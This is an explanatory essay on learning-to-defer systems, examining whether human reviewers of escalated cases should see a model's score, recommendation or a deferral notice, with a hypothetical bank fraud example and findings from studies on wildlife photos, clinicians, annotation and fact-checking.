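# Showing or hiding model scores from reviewers of escalated cases

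## What a reviewer of an escalated case can be shown

Many organisations use a machine-learning model to decide cases where its confidence is high, and send the rest to a member of staff for review. Computer scientists call this selective prediction, or learning to defer. The system's designers must decide how much of the model's output to show the reviewer.

A hypothetical bank uses a model that gives every card payment a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank clears payments that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.7 and sends the rest to its staff. This middle range is called the borderline band. Each payment in it is an escalated case, and the employee who decides the case is the reviewer.

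Suppose a payment scores 0.55. The model's recommendation is "fraud", a label without a number, because fraud is slightly more likely than not. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own recommendation, here 55%. For a payment that scores 0.35, the recommendation is "legitimate" and the confidence is 65%, so confidence differs from the score in the lower half of the band. Scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that about 60% of all payments scoring 0.6 are fraud. If the bank's scores are calibrated, the model's recommendations on escalated payments are right between 50% and 70% of the time, and 60% on average if the scores are spread evenly over the band.

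Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a real system much like this to find animals in wildlife photographs. They searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best combined accuracy of model and people, with a cap on how many images people would have to look at. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it passed to people.

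Reviewers of escalated cases see the model's advice where it is weakest. A score of 0.55 may still be useful to them, but it may also lead to over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. The opposite error, under-reliance, means ignoring the model when it is right. Blind review hides the score and the recommendation, while visible review shows one or both from the start. Several other displays show more than blind review but less than the full score.

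### From a blank screen to the exact score

| Display | What the screen adds to the record of a payment at 0.55 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No trace of the model |
| Deferral notice | "The model was unsure about this payment" |
| Evidence without a verdict | "New device. Delivery address first used today. Customer since 2011" |
| Coarse category | "Medium risk" |
| Recommendation | "Fraud" |
| Exact score | "0.55 probability of fraud" |

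A table makes the order look more exact than it is. Evidence alone can reveal the model's recommendation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which models how assistance changes decisions, defines an "explanation only" display that highlights the features that contributed most to a recommendation but hides the recommendation itself. If those features are a new device and an unfamiliar address, most reviewers will guess what the model recommended. How much a risk category reveals depends on where the designer sets its boundaries. A "medium risk" category for scores from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't reveal the recommendation, but two categories that meet at 0.5 do.

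Even the exact score can be shown in several forms. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had high-school students read knee X-rays with the help of a classifier. The screen showed the classifier's certainty as |2p − 1|, where p is its probability. On that scale, the bank's 0.55 becomes 10%. A reviewer who read the 10% as the model's chance of being right would greatly underestimate that chance.

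When to show the model's output is a separate choice. In judge-first review, the reviewer records a judgment, then sees the output and may revise. The students with the X-rays, for example, ticked the features they could see, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before the classifier's panel appeared. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists related methods, such as showing a recommendation only on request or after a 30-second wait. According to the studies it cites, people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, and people who decide first rely less on wrong recommendations.

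Leaving the model's output off the screen also hides less than it seems to. Staff who know the bank's routing rule know that every payment in their queue scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so they know the model deferred each one. If the scores are calibrated, they also know that between 30% and 70% of the queue is fraudulent, far more than in ordinary traffic. To blind reviewers fully, the bank would have to mix in decoys, payments that the model had already cleared or blocked, so that reviewers could no longer infer a payment's score from its presence in the queue. Bondi and colleagues did without decoys in their experiment by not telling participants that the model had deferred all 80 photographs. An employer could hardly keep such a fact from permanent staff. Decoys take up reviewers' time, but they also lead to human checks of cases that would otherwise get none.

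### Anchoring, automation bias and taking advice

The usual argument for hiding a score is that people anchor on it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

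The wheel's number had no bearing on the question, so all of its influence was error. A fraud score carries information, so a reviewer who moves some way towards it may be right to do so. For escalated cases, anchoring can only mean that a value seen early influences a later judgment more than its information warrants.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, gives a rule of thumb that people should give about half the weight to advice that is well meant and independent of their own first estimate. They typically give it about 30%. Half is right only if the adviser is roughly as good as the person advised, which is doubtful inside a borderline band. It is also doubtful that the score is independent of the reviewer's estimate. A reviewer who has noticed the new delivery address and then sees a score that rests largely on that address may count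 the same clue twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, when the person's information and the machine's overlap heavily, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the person does better alone until the machine is good enough to decide alone.

Reviewers can rely on a score the right amount overall but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which some people predicted an outcome before seeing an algorithm's risk assessment and others saw the assessment from the start. Predicting first brought people's overall reliance closer to the appropriate level, but it did not necessarily help them tell when the algorithm's judgment was better than their own.

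Automation bias is a broader failing, in which people let a machine's output replace their own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides it into omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where someone follows the aid without checking or despite contrary evidence. In a flight simulation with 80 students, half had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments could not. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for those without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because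 the aid was right about nearly everything else.

Anchoring requires a value, so it cannot explain omission errors, which can occur with no number on the screen. The nearest equivalent to an omission error in the bank's queue is a reviewer checking only the warning signs that an evidence panel lists, whereas anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything. Anchoring and automation bias overlap when a reviewer adjusts too little away from a wrong recommendation, and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of that bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

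Reviewers can still be anchored in judge-first review, because people also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the series start at 1 and 2,250 among those who saw it start at 8. The correct answer is 40,320. A reviewer who has just typed "legitimate" may likewise stick to that verdict when a sound recommendation contradicts it.

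### Accuracy, time and effort

Suppose that on escalated payments the bank's reviewers, working blind, are right 70% of the time and the model 60%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 payments, both are right on 42, both are wrong on 12, only the reviewer is right on 28, and only the model is right on 18. Showing reviewers the model's recommendation can correct their mistakes only on the 18, while over-reliance on it can introduce mistakes on the 28. Accuracy improves if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. A reviewer who follows the model at random will become less accurate on average, because when the two disagree the reviewer is right more often.

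The most common reason for showing the model's output anyway is to save time, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a very small test in which two people labelled the emotions in short texts. When the experimenters hid the model's labels, agreement with the model fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they put the labels back. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found no time saving in a labelling experiment with 410 people. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per item, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. They may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

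Effort also matters because disagreeing with a recommendation on the screen can take more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that, "according to the AI", came from tables in company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. That group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not suffer (68% with the typing, 66% without). People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Everyone saw the suggested figures, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding them. But a bank that lets reviewers agree with a click and makes them write a paragraph to disagree biases them towards the model's recommendation, which can only happen if they see it.

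### Blind verdicts as a check on the model

Besides using reviewers' verdicts to decide individual payments, the bank will want to compare them with the model's recommendations to check whether the model still performs well. It may also add the verdicts to the model's training data. Both uses depend on the verdicts being the reviewers' own.

In the example above, reviewer and model agree on 54% of payments, the 42 that both get right and the 12 that both get wrong. Now put the recommendation on screen, and suppose that reviewers copy it on a random 20% of payments and judge the rest as before. Agreement becomes

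0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.632,

or about 63%. The model is no better than it was. The reviewers are slightly worse, since their accuracy has slipped from 70% to 68%, too small a change for most managers to notice.

The error grows when the bank uses agreement to estimate the model's accuracy. If reviewers are right 70% of the time and the model is right with probability m, blind agreement is 0.7m + 0.3(1 − m), or 0.3 + 0.4m. Solving for m, the bank gets the true accuracy of 60% from the 54% agreement under blind review, but 83% from the 63.2% agreement under visible review. If the model then decayed until it was no better than a coin toss, agreement under visible review would still be 60%, higher than the 54% under blind review when the model worked.

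Schroeder and colleagues measured the same inflation with real people. Their annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York and decided which of 20 themes each one touched on. Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a majority vote decided each theme. Among annotators who did not see GPT-4's proposed labels, the majority chose 40% of them. Among those who did, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators found one theme, people basing their decisions on data, in 4 excerpts without the suggestions and in 19 with them.

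The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the right labels and penalises it for adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the blind labels, while the same output scored 0.79 against the labels people had made with its suggestions in view. The task was interpretive and the annotators were not experts, so some of the suggestions may well have improved the labels, and specialists might have been less influenced by them. Even so, the second score is not a sound measure of the model, because people had seen its suggestions when they made the labels used to grade it.

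Adding reviewers does not fix this. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators endorsed was 8% when they worked blind and 38% when the interface had highlighted its choices in advance. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. Such unanimity could therefore mislead a manager, who would normally read it as a sign of careful work.

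A model can also share errors with the labels used to measure whether it helps reviewers, which is harder to notice. Baltay and colleagues' classifier had learned from the labels of a public X-ray collection, and against labels from that same collection its help appeared to raise the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images afresh, without seeing the old labels or the classifier's output. On the 27 of 50 images that this panel could classify clearly, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel's members often disagreed with one another, so their grades are more an alternative standard than a definitive one. They gave the other 23 images a grade that counts as neither healthy nor diseased, and the apparent benefit had been concentrated in those images. Escalated cases are likely to include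 many that are similarly hard to classify.

Judge-first review preserves a reviewer's independent verdict, provided the reviewer cannot change it later. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, withheld its models' answers until annotators had submitted their own, to keep those judgments independent. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI agents in online commerce, used the method to check an automated judge that marked the agents' work. Six participants recorded whether each of 100 answers had solved the user's task, and the interface locked their verdicts before revealing the judge's mark and reasoning. The majority verdict before the reveal matched the judge's on 76 answers. After the reveal, 84% of individual responses agreed with the judge. Majority votes and individual responses are not strictly comparable, so the rise is suggestive at most, and *RITE* treats only the figure from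 before the reveal as evidence of the judge's accuracy.

The bank could also show the model's output for most payments and hide it on a random sample. With blind agreement of 54% and visible agreement of 63.2%, it would estimate the rate of copying at 20%, because the 9.2-point increase is 20% of the 46 points between blind agreement and 100%. Several hundred payments in each group would be enough to tell the two figures apart. The estimate counts every switch towards the model as copying, even when the reviewer had good reason to switch. Separating those cases would require a record of who turned out to be right.

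## Telling reviewers only that the model was unsure: wildlife photos and hospital patients

With a deferral notice, the smallest addition to blind review, reviewers learn that the model was unsure but not what it predicted. Bondi and colleagues ran the first direct test of such a notice, using photographs that their wildlife system had escalated.

The photographs came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten showed no animal, because heat or wind had set off the camera, and the system was meant to filter these out. It escalated about 1% of all the photographs. At that rate, a conservation team with 109,000 photographs a month would have to check roughly 1,000 of them. The researchers estimated that this would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours to check them all.

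### Four displays for wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, taught them to read wildlife photos and let them practise on ten with the model's help. Each person then judged 80 escalated photos, 20 under each of four displays, in mixed order.

| Display | Message on the screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
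| Recommendation | "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers report for pairs of displays. Accuracy was 60.4% with the notice on screen and 57.4% without it. It was 57.8% with the recommendation and 60.2% without it. Both differences were statistically significant. If reviewers handled 1,000 escalated photographs a month, the 3.5-point gain from showing the notice instead of a blank screen would mean about 35 more correct answers.

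The notice told people nothing about the photograph except that the model was unsure. Bondi and colleagues suspect it helped because people concentrated harder once they knew this, but that remains a guess because the researchers didn't record how long people took.

Another possible explanation is that each participant saw photographs both with and without the notice. A participant who had just seen several marked "AI model deferred" might assume that an unmarked one was easy and look at it less carefully. Some of the notice's advantage would then come from carelessness over the unmarked photographs. The bank's reviewers would see no unmarked cases, because the model deferred every payment in their queue, and they may soon stop reading a notice that appears on every case.

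The practice round probably also made the recommendations look better than they were. The model was right on nine of the ten practice photographs but only half of the 80 that followed, and the notice was the only sign of the difference. Since the bank's staff know why cases reach them, the more useful comparison for the bank is between the notice alone, at 61.9%, and the notice with the recommendation, at about 59%.

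### Why the recommendations misled more than they helped

Bondi and colleagues measured the recommendation's influence by comparing how many people agreed with the model on each photograph with and without its recommendation on the screen. Showing it raised agreement by 8 percentage points on average. The rise was 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their answers and 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Reviewers of escalated cases will often be unsure themselves, so they are probably easier to sway than people doing routine work.

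This influence did more harm than good. Compared with showing nothing, showing the model's recommendation without a notice raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Accuracy in those wrong cases was 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues explain the difference by how often people agreed with the model before they saw its recommendation. When the model was right, people who saw no message agreed with it 69.6% of the time, so the recommendation could correct at most the remaining 30.4% of answers. When the model was wrong, people agreed with it only 44.9% of the time. The other 55.1% of answers were correct, and the model's recommendation could lead people to change any of them to a wrong answer.

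Dividing the changes in accuracy by these margins gives the rate at which people switched, which was 17% (5.1 out of 30.4) where the model was right and 16% (8.7 out of 55.1) where it was wrong. Both percentages are approximate, because the agreement rates are averages over photographs and the accuracy figures are averages over people. People followed right and wrong recommendations at about the same rate, but the wrong ones changed accuracy more because people had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix.

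The researchers link this asymmetry to people and the model tending to err on the same photographs. People's ratings did correlate with the model's scores, but only weakly (0.27). The asymmetry can also arise without shared errors. The hypothetical bank's reviewers err independently of the model, yet a visible recommendation could still change 28 of every 100 verdicts from right to wrong and only 18 from wrong to right. The gap of 10 is the difference between the reviewers' accuracy of 70% and the model's 60%.

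The same subtraction works for any reviewer and any model. When the two share errors, the model's recommendation can spoil fewer right answers and repair fewer wrong ones. Both counts fall by the same number, so the difference between them stays the same. If reviewers switch from right to wrong at the same rate as from wrong to right, seeing the recommendation lowers their accuracy whenever they are more accurate than the model on the cases they review.

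When the model got a photograph wrong, participants were right about half the time, about what they would have scored by guessing, under every display except the recommendation alone. Escalation is supposed to bring in someone who can catch the model's mistakes. A reviewer who has difficulty with the same cases the model gets wrong can correct few of them, whatever the display shows.

The notice protected people from wrong recommendations. When they saw both messages, people were right about half the time on the photographs that the model got wrong, compared with 41.9% when they saw the recommendation without the notice. Their overall accuracy was close to their accuracy with neither message, which suggests that they largely discounted a recommendation once they knew the model was unsure of it.

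Two conservation experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, though their other results differed from each other. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise.

### A notice in place of a diagnosis

A notice that the model was unsure worked less well with hospital clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one of these or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely each cause was and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids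 for COPD.

The cases came from 45 real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the true diagnoses. Each clinician assessed nine of the patients, the first three without any model. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for each cause, where a score above 50 meant that the patient probably had it. The remaining 134 saw the same display, except that the words "the model defers to you" replaced some of the scores. Everyone in this second group first had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

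The researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses. They hid every score on the wrong side of 50, plus enough correct ones that about 11% of the hidden scores were right. The table covers only the conditions with these scores, and compares clinicians who had no model, those who saw the scores and those who saw the notice instead. False positives are conditions the clinician diagnosed or treated but the patient did not have. False negatives are conditions the patient had but the clinician missed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from having no model.

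| Measure | No model | Scores shown | Notice instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

The diagnosis figures come from the first version of the paper, and the treatment figures come from a later reanalysis that changed the numbers somewhat. In the first version, treatment accuracy was 64%, 53% and 58%.

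Seeing the wrong scores clearly made clinicians less accurate. Replacing the scores with the notice brought diagnostic accuracy to within two points of its level without a model, but treatment accuracy recovered less than half of its loss. It remained 7 points below its level without a model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published tests compare the wrong-score cases and the notice cases only with the cases without a model, not with each other.

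With the notice, unnecessary treatments fell back to the level seen without a model, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Nearly all the hidden scores were wrong, so a patient who had pneumonia would nearly always have had a hidden score that pointed to "unlikely". Clinicians failed to treat 41% of the conditions that needed treatment when they were shown such scores, and 42% when they saw only "the model defers to you". On average, they responded to the notice much as they would have responded to a low score.

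Jabbour and colleagues argue that in this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice such a shift.

There are reasons for caution about the extra missed treatments. The researchers' preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant. Clinicians also always saw the cases without a model first. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups afterwards, so tiredness, or anything else that made clinicians treat less as the survey went on, could have contributed. Starting some clinicians with the model and others without it would have shown whether it did.

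### How clinicians may have read the notice

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that clinicians took a deferral to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition, even though they had confirmed at the start that it did not mean this. The other is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees high scores for heart failure and COPD, but only a deferral notice for pneumonia, may give less thought to pneumonia as a cause.

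Prior experience with decision-support tools may matter too. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with the notice than without a model among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group contained more men, more physicians and older people, so something other than experience could explain it.

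If clinicians did read the notice as a reason to hold back, they drew the opposite conclusion from the one a genuine deferral would support. The researchers set the model's dividing line so that the share of patients above it matched how common each condition was, which for COPD was 8%. A patient close to that line therefore had a higher score than most patients. With a model that defers when a score is close to the line, "unsure about COPD" should make a clinician more suspicious than usual. The same is true at the bank, where fraud is much commoner among escalated payments than in ordinary traffic. (In the experiment itself, a deferral depended on whether the score was wrong, so it carried no such message.)

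Reviewers told only that "the model was unsure" have to work out for themselves how often the payments in their queue are fraudulent. A notice could instead state the rate, for example that about half turn out to be fraudulent, without revealing anything about an individual payment. Neither experiment tried such wording.

The notice also made patients seem harder to diagnose. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty at 1.17 on average without a model, 1.20 when they saw the scores and 1.27 when they saw the notice. The increase is small, but it fits the suggestion that people who see a notice expect a hard case. Someone looking for a distant antelope can respond by looking longer, but a clinician with a fixed set of test results has less to gain from a second look and may instead become reluctant to treat.

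The two experiments also differed in how much they hid. For each wildlife photograph, the model gave one answer, which was either shown or hidden. The clinicians saw some of the model's answers but not others, so they could infer something from which ones were missing. The bank's single fraud score is more like the wildlife case. It would be more like the hospital case if the model produced separate scores for stolen cards, account takeovers and false refund claims, and the screen hid only the ones it was unsure about.

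### How the choice of cases favoured hiding

In both experiments, the hidden output was worse than a real system's would usually be. Bondi and colleagues chose their 80 photographs to include equal numbers of animals found, animals missed, empty scenes recognised and false alarms. The model's accuracy was therefore 50% on these photographs, compared with 57.7% on all the photographs the system escalated.

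Their figures allow a rough correction. If a share m of the recommendations is right, showing them gains 5.1 points on that share and loses 8.7 on the rest, so the change in accuracy is

5.1m − 8.7(1 − m).

At 50% model accuracy, as in the experiment, this is a loss of 1.8 points. The loss shrinks to about 0.7 points at 57.7% accuracy and becomes a gain above 63%. The calculation assumes that people would be swayed equally often at every level of model accuracy. It compares the recommendation with a blank screen because the published figures aren't enough to do the same calculation for the notice.

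The hospital experiment was much further from practice. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated model's recommendation is right at least half the time, however low its confidence, so no rule based on that confidence could produce a batch in which only 11% are right. If one did, the hospital could reverse the model's answers. Jabbour and colleagues wanted to study how clinicians respond to a deferral separately from how well a system picks the cases to defer. That is a reasonable aim, but the size of the benefit they found from hiding the recommendations is a poor guide to what a real hospital would gain.

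Hiding a correct score lowers accuracy, and the same experiment helps estimate by how much. On conditions whose scores the researchers had not marked for hiding, seeing the scores raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. On conditions whose scores they had marked, clinicians who saw the notice were right 55% of the time, and those who saw the wrong scores were right 50% of the time. Hiding a score therefore adds about 5 points when the score is wrong and loses about 5 when it is right, so for treatment it improves overall accuracy only if fewer than half of the hidden scores are right. For diagnosis, the first version's figures give a gain of 8 points and a loss of 5, so hiding helps only if fewer than about 62% of the hidden scores are right.

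These estimates are crude because they treat the two sets of conditions as interchangeable and assume that a notice does no harm where the score would have been right. If it does harm there, the break-even points are even lower.

The bank's recommendations on escalated payments are right about 60% of the time. On these numbers, hiding them would make little difference, and which choice did better could depend on which outcome the bank measured, much as it could depend on whether a hospital counted diagnoses or treatments. Neither experiment tested hiding a calibrated model's scores or showing reviewers evidence without a verdict.

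### Effects on later decisions

A notice on one escalated case can change how people treat advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People answered first, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's advice. Some received advice every time. The others learned at the start that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions.

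Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had seen the notices switched to the advised option 53.3% of the time on the last two decisions, compared with 38.2% for those who had always had advice. Among everyone else, the notices appeared to have a small opposite effect (68.1% compared with 73.4%), though that drop was not significant on its own. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were but not on their actual accuracy.

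The notices seem to have kept the confident participants from tiring of the advice. On questions they had first answered wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who saw the notices, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The researchers attribute this to the effort of weighing up one recommendation after another, and confident participants who had seen the notices did report less mental strain. But the researchers estimate that the lower strain explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

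The participants in this experiment were not reviewers of escalated cases, and telling people that no advice is available is not quite the same as telling them the model was unsure. Still, the finding complicates measuring over-reliance by hiding the model's output on a random sample of payments, because staff who sometimes see a blank or a notice may respond differently to the recommendations they do see. If the bank's experienced reviewers are like the confident participants, the sampling itself would make them follow the model more often.

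### Why simulations of escalation can mislead

Researchers usually evaluate escalation without telling any reviewers that the model was unsure. They collect answers from the model and from people working alone, then calculate how a combined system would have scored by using the model's answer where its confidence is high and the person's answer everywhere else. This takes little effort and lets them compare hundreds of thresholds on the same data. They assume that people will answer an escalated case exactly as they answered it alone.

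The two experiments show how far off such a simulation can be. For the wildlife photographs, it would have put people's accuracy at 58.4%, the figure for a blank screen, but they reached 61.9% when shown a notice. For the hospital patients, it would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31% of needed treatments on the deferred conditions, but they missed 42%. The simulation would have underestimated performance in the first case and overestimated it in the second, so no standard correction can be applied.

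*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) simulated a system that either accepted the model's answer or kept the participant's, depending on the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. The system was more accurate than participants using any of the displays tested on that task. But the participants could see the model's probabilities when they answered, and no separate group worked under the simulated arrangement, so the paper treats the result only as a reference point.

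People's answers also depend on which other cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that escalation can distort the mix of cases reviewers see. They applied three common escalation methods to chest X-rays, with the rarer class making up about 3% of the training images. When the methods escalated a tenth of all cases, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

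The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images, all deferred by a model, into smooth and not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when nine in ten were. Participants became worse at recognising whichever type was more common, apparently because a long run of the same answer made them doubt it. In the unbalanced sets, the longer someone had been giving one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched.

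The 90% mix is extreme, and participants got no feedback on their answers. Still, they judged the same galaxy differently depending on which other galaxies were in the queue, an effect that a simulation built from answers to a balanced set would miss. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the cases may be unevenly mixed. This is another reason for a notice stating how common fraud is in the queue.

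A sounder approach is to collect answers under each display that the designer is considering. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, work out how to use such data. They have different people judge the same case with and without the extra information, which may be a model's recommendation, and estimate how often people get cases of that kind wrong under each condition. The value of showing the information for a case x is then

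V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the chance of an error without it and r₁ the chance of an error with it. Suppose that reviewers misjudge 30% of payments from new devices when working blind and 25% with the recommendation in view. The value is 0.05, and the bank should show the recommendation. If for overseas payments the error rate rises from 30% to 36%, the value is −0.06 and the bank should hide it. Where showing the information costs money or time, Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is to spend the budget on the cases with the highest positive values.

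Their proof that such data reveal the true values assumes that a person's answer depends only on what the screen shows for that case. The finance experiment gives reason to doubt this, because notices on earlier decisions changed how people used later advice. A bank that adopted such a policy would therefore have to recheck error rates once the policy was running, with reviewers who knew that the recommendation was sometimes hidden.

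Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two user studies comparing their learned policy with letting people choose when to see the information. The policy did better on one task and about equally well on the other. One possible reason for this uneven advantage is that people seemed less inclined to follow a prediction the system supplied unasked than one they had requested.

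## Showing, hiding or coarsening the score in a fact-checking experiment

Suppose that half of the bank's escalated payments are clear to a reviewer, who gets 85% of them right, and half are unclear, where the reviewer gets 55% right. Working blind, the reviewer is right 70% of the time overall. The bank then shows a score that gives the model's recommendation a 60% chance of being right, independently of the reviewer's own judgment. A reviewer who follows the model only on the unclear payments improves to 72.5%, the average of 85% and 60%. But if the same reviewer also copies the model on one clear payment in five, the gain disappears:

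0.5 × (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%) + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

The score helps this reviewer only if they know which of their judgments are weak. A second reviewer, who is right on 70% of payments of every kind, has no weak judgments to replace. Take 100 payments that score 0.6, of which 60 are fraudulent. The second reviewer wrongly clears 18 of the 60 and rightly clears 28 of the other 40. A verdict of "legitimate" is therefore right 28 times out of 46, or 61% of the time, even though the score suggests fraud. The reviewer should stick to their own verdict at any score between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.7 a verdict of "legitimate" is right exactly half the time, and the reviewer should replace it with the score's prediction only above that point.

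The bank would choose the same two thresholds if it escalated every payment on which this reviewer is more accurate than the model. If the reviewer's judgments are all equally reliable, no score between those thresholds is strong enough to justify overruling one. Showing the score can help only if reviewers are more confident in some judgments than in others, and the more confident judgments are more often correct.

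### Accuracy at each score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They define V(x) as the share of cases that people get right when they see a score of x. (Giacchetta and colleagues used the same letter for the gain from showing information. Here it means accuracy itself.)

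If reviewers see every score, their accuracy is the average of V over all the scores in the queue. If they know only the average score, their accuracy is V at that average. So

gain from showing the scores = average of V(x) − V(average x).

Suppose half of the bank's queue scores 0.4 and the other half 0.6, so the average is 0.5. The table gives V for the two reviewers above and for a third, who is like the first but copies the model on 40% of clear payments. A score of 0.5 favours neither answer, so reviewers cannot copy the model from it.

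| Reviewer | V(0.4) | V(0.5) | V(0.6) | Gain from showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model only on unclear payments | 72.5% | 70% | 72.5% | +2.5 points |
| Is equally reliable on all payments | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Also copies the model on 40% of clear payments | 67.5% | 70% | 67.5% | −2.5 points |

The first reviewer's accuracy curve, V, is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. Average accuracy at the two scores is therefore at least as high as accuracy at their midpoint, so showing the scores helps. If V is flat, showing them makes no difference to accuracy. The third reviewer's V bulges upwards in the middle, so accuracy is higher at the midpoint and the bank should hide the scores.

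The same curve shows which cases to escalate. A case should go to a person only where V(x) is higher than the model's confidence, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. Reviewers who used scores perfectly would never be less accurate than the model, because they could always copy its answer. Real reviewers can be less accurate, and where they are, the system would do better to decide alone.

The method makes the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the average of the scores behind a message. People who learn that a statement scored 0.7 must be exactly as accurate as people who learn that it scored either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. This assumption fails if people have the same information as the model. Both would then be right about half the time on statements that score 0.5. But if half the statements in a batch score 1 (certainly true) and half score 0 (certainly false),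 the average is also 0.5, and people would judge every statement correctly.

### Measuring the curve

To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, about two thirds of which were true. The screen showed GPT-4o's calibrated probability that the statement was true and a link to a Google search on the statement's subject. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants could find information it could not. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. They learned the right answer after each statement.

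People who saw the score were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone at 73.3%, but the two differed widely at particular scores. At a score of 0.5, people got 62% right, where GPT-4o's answer was no better than a guess. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people were less accurate than GPT-4o and would have done better to copy its score.

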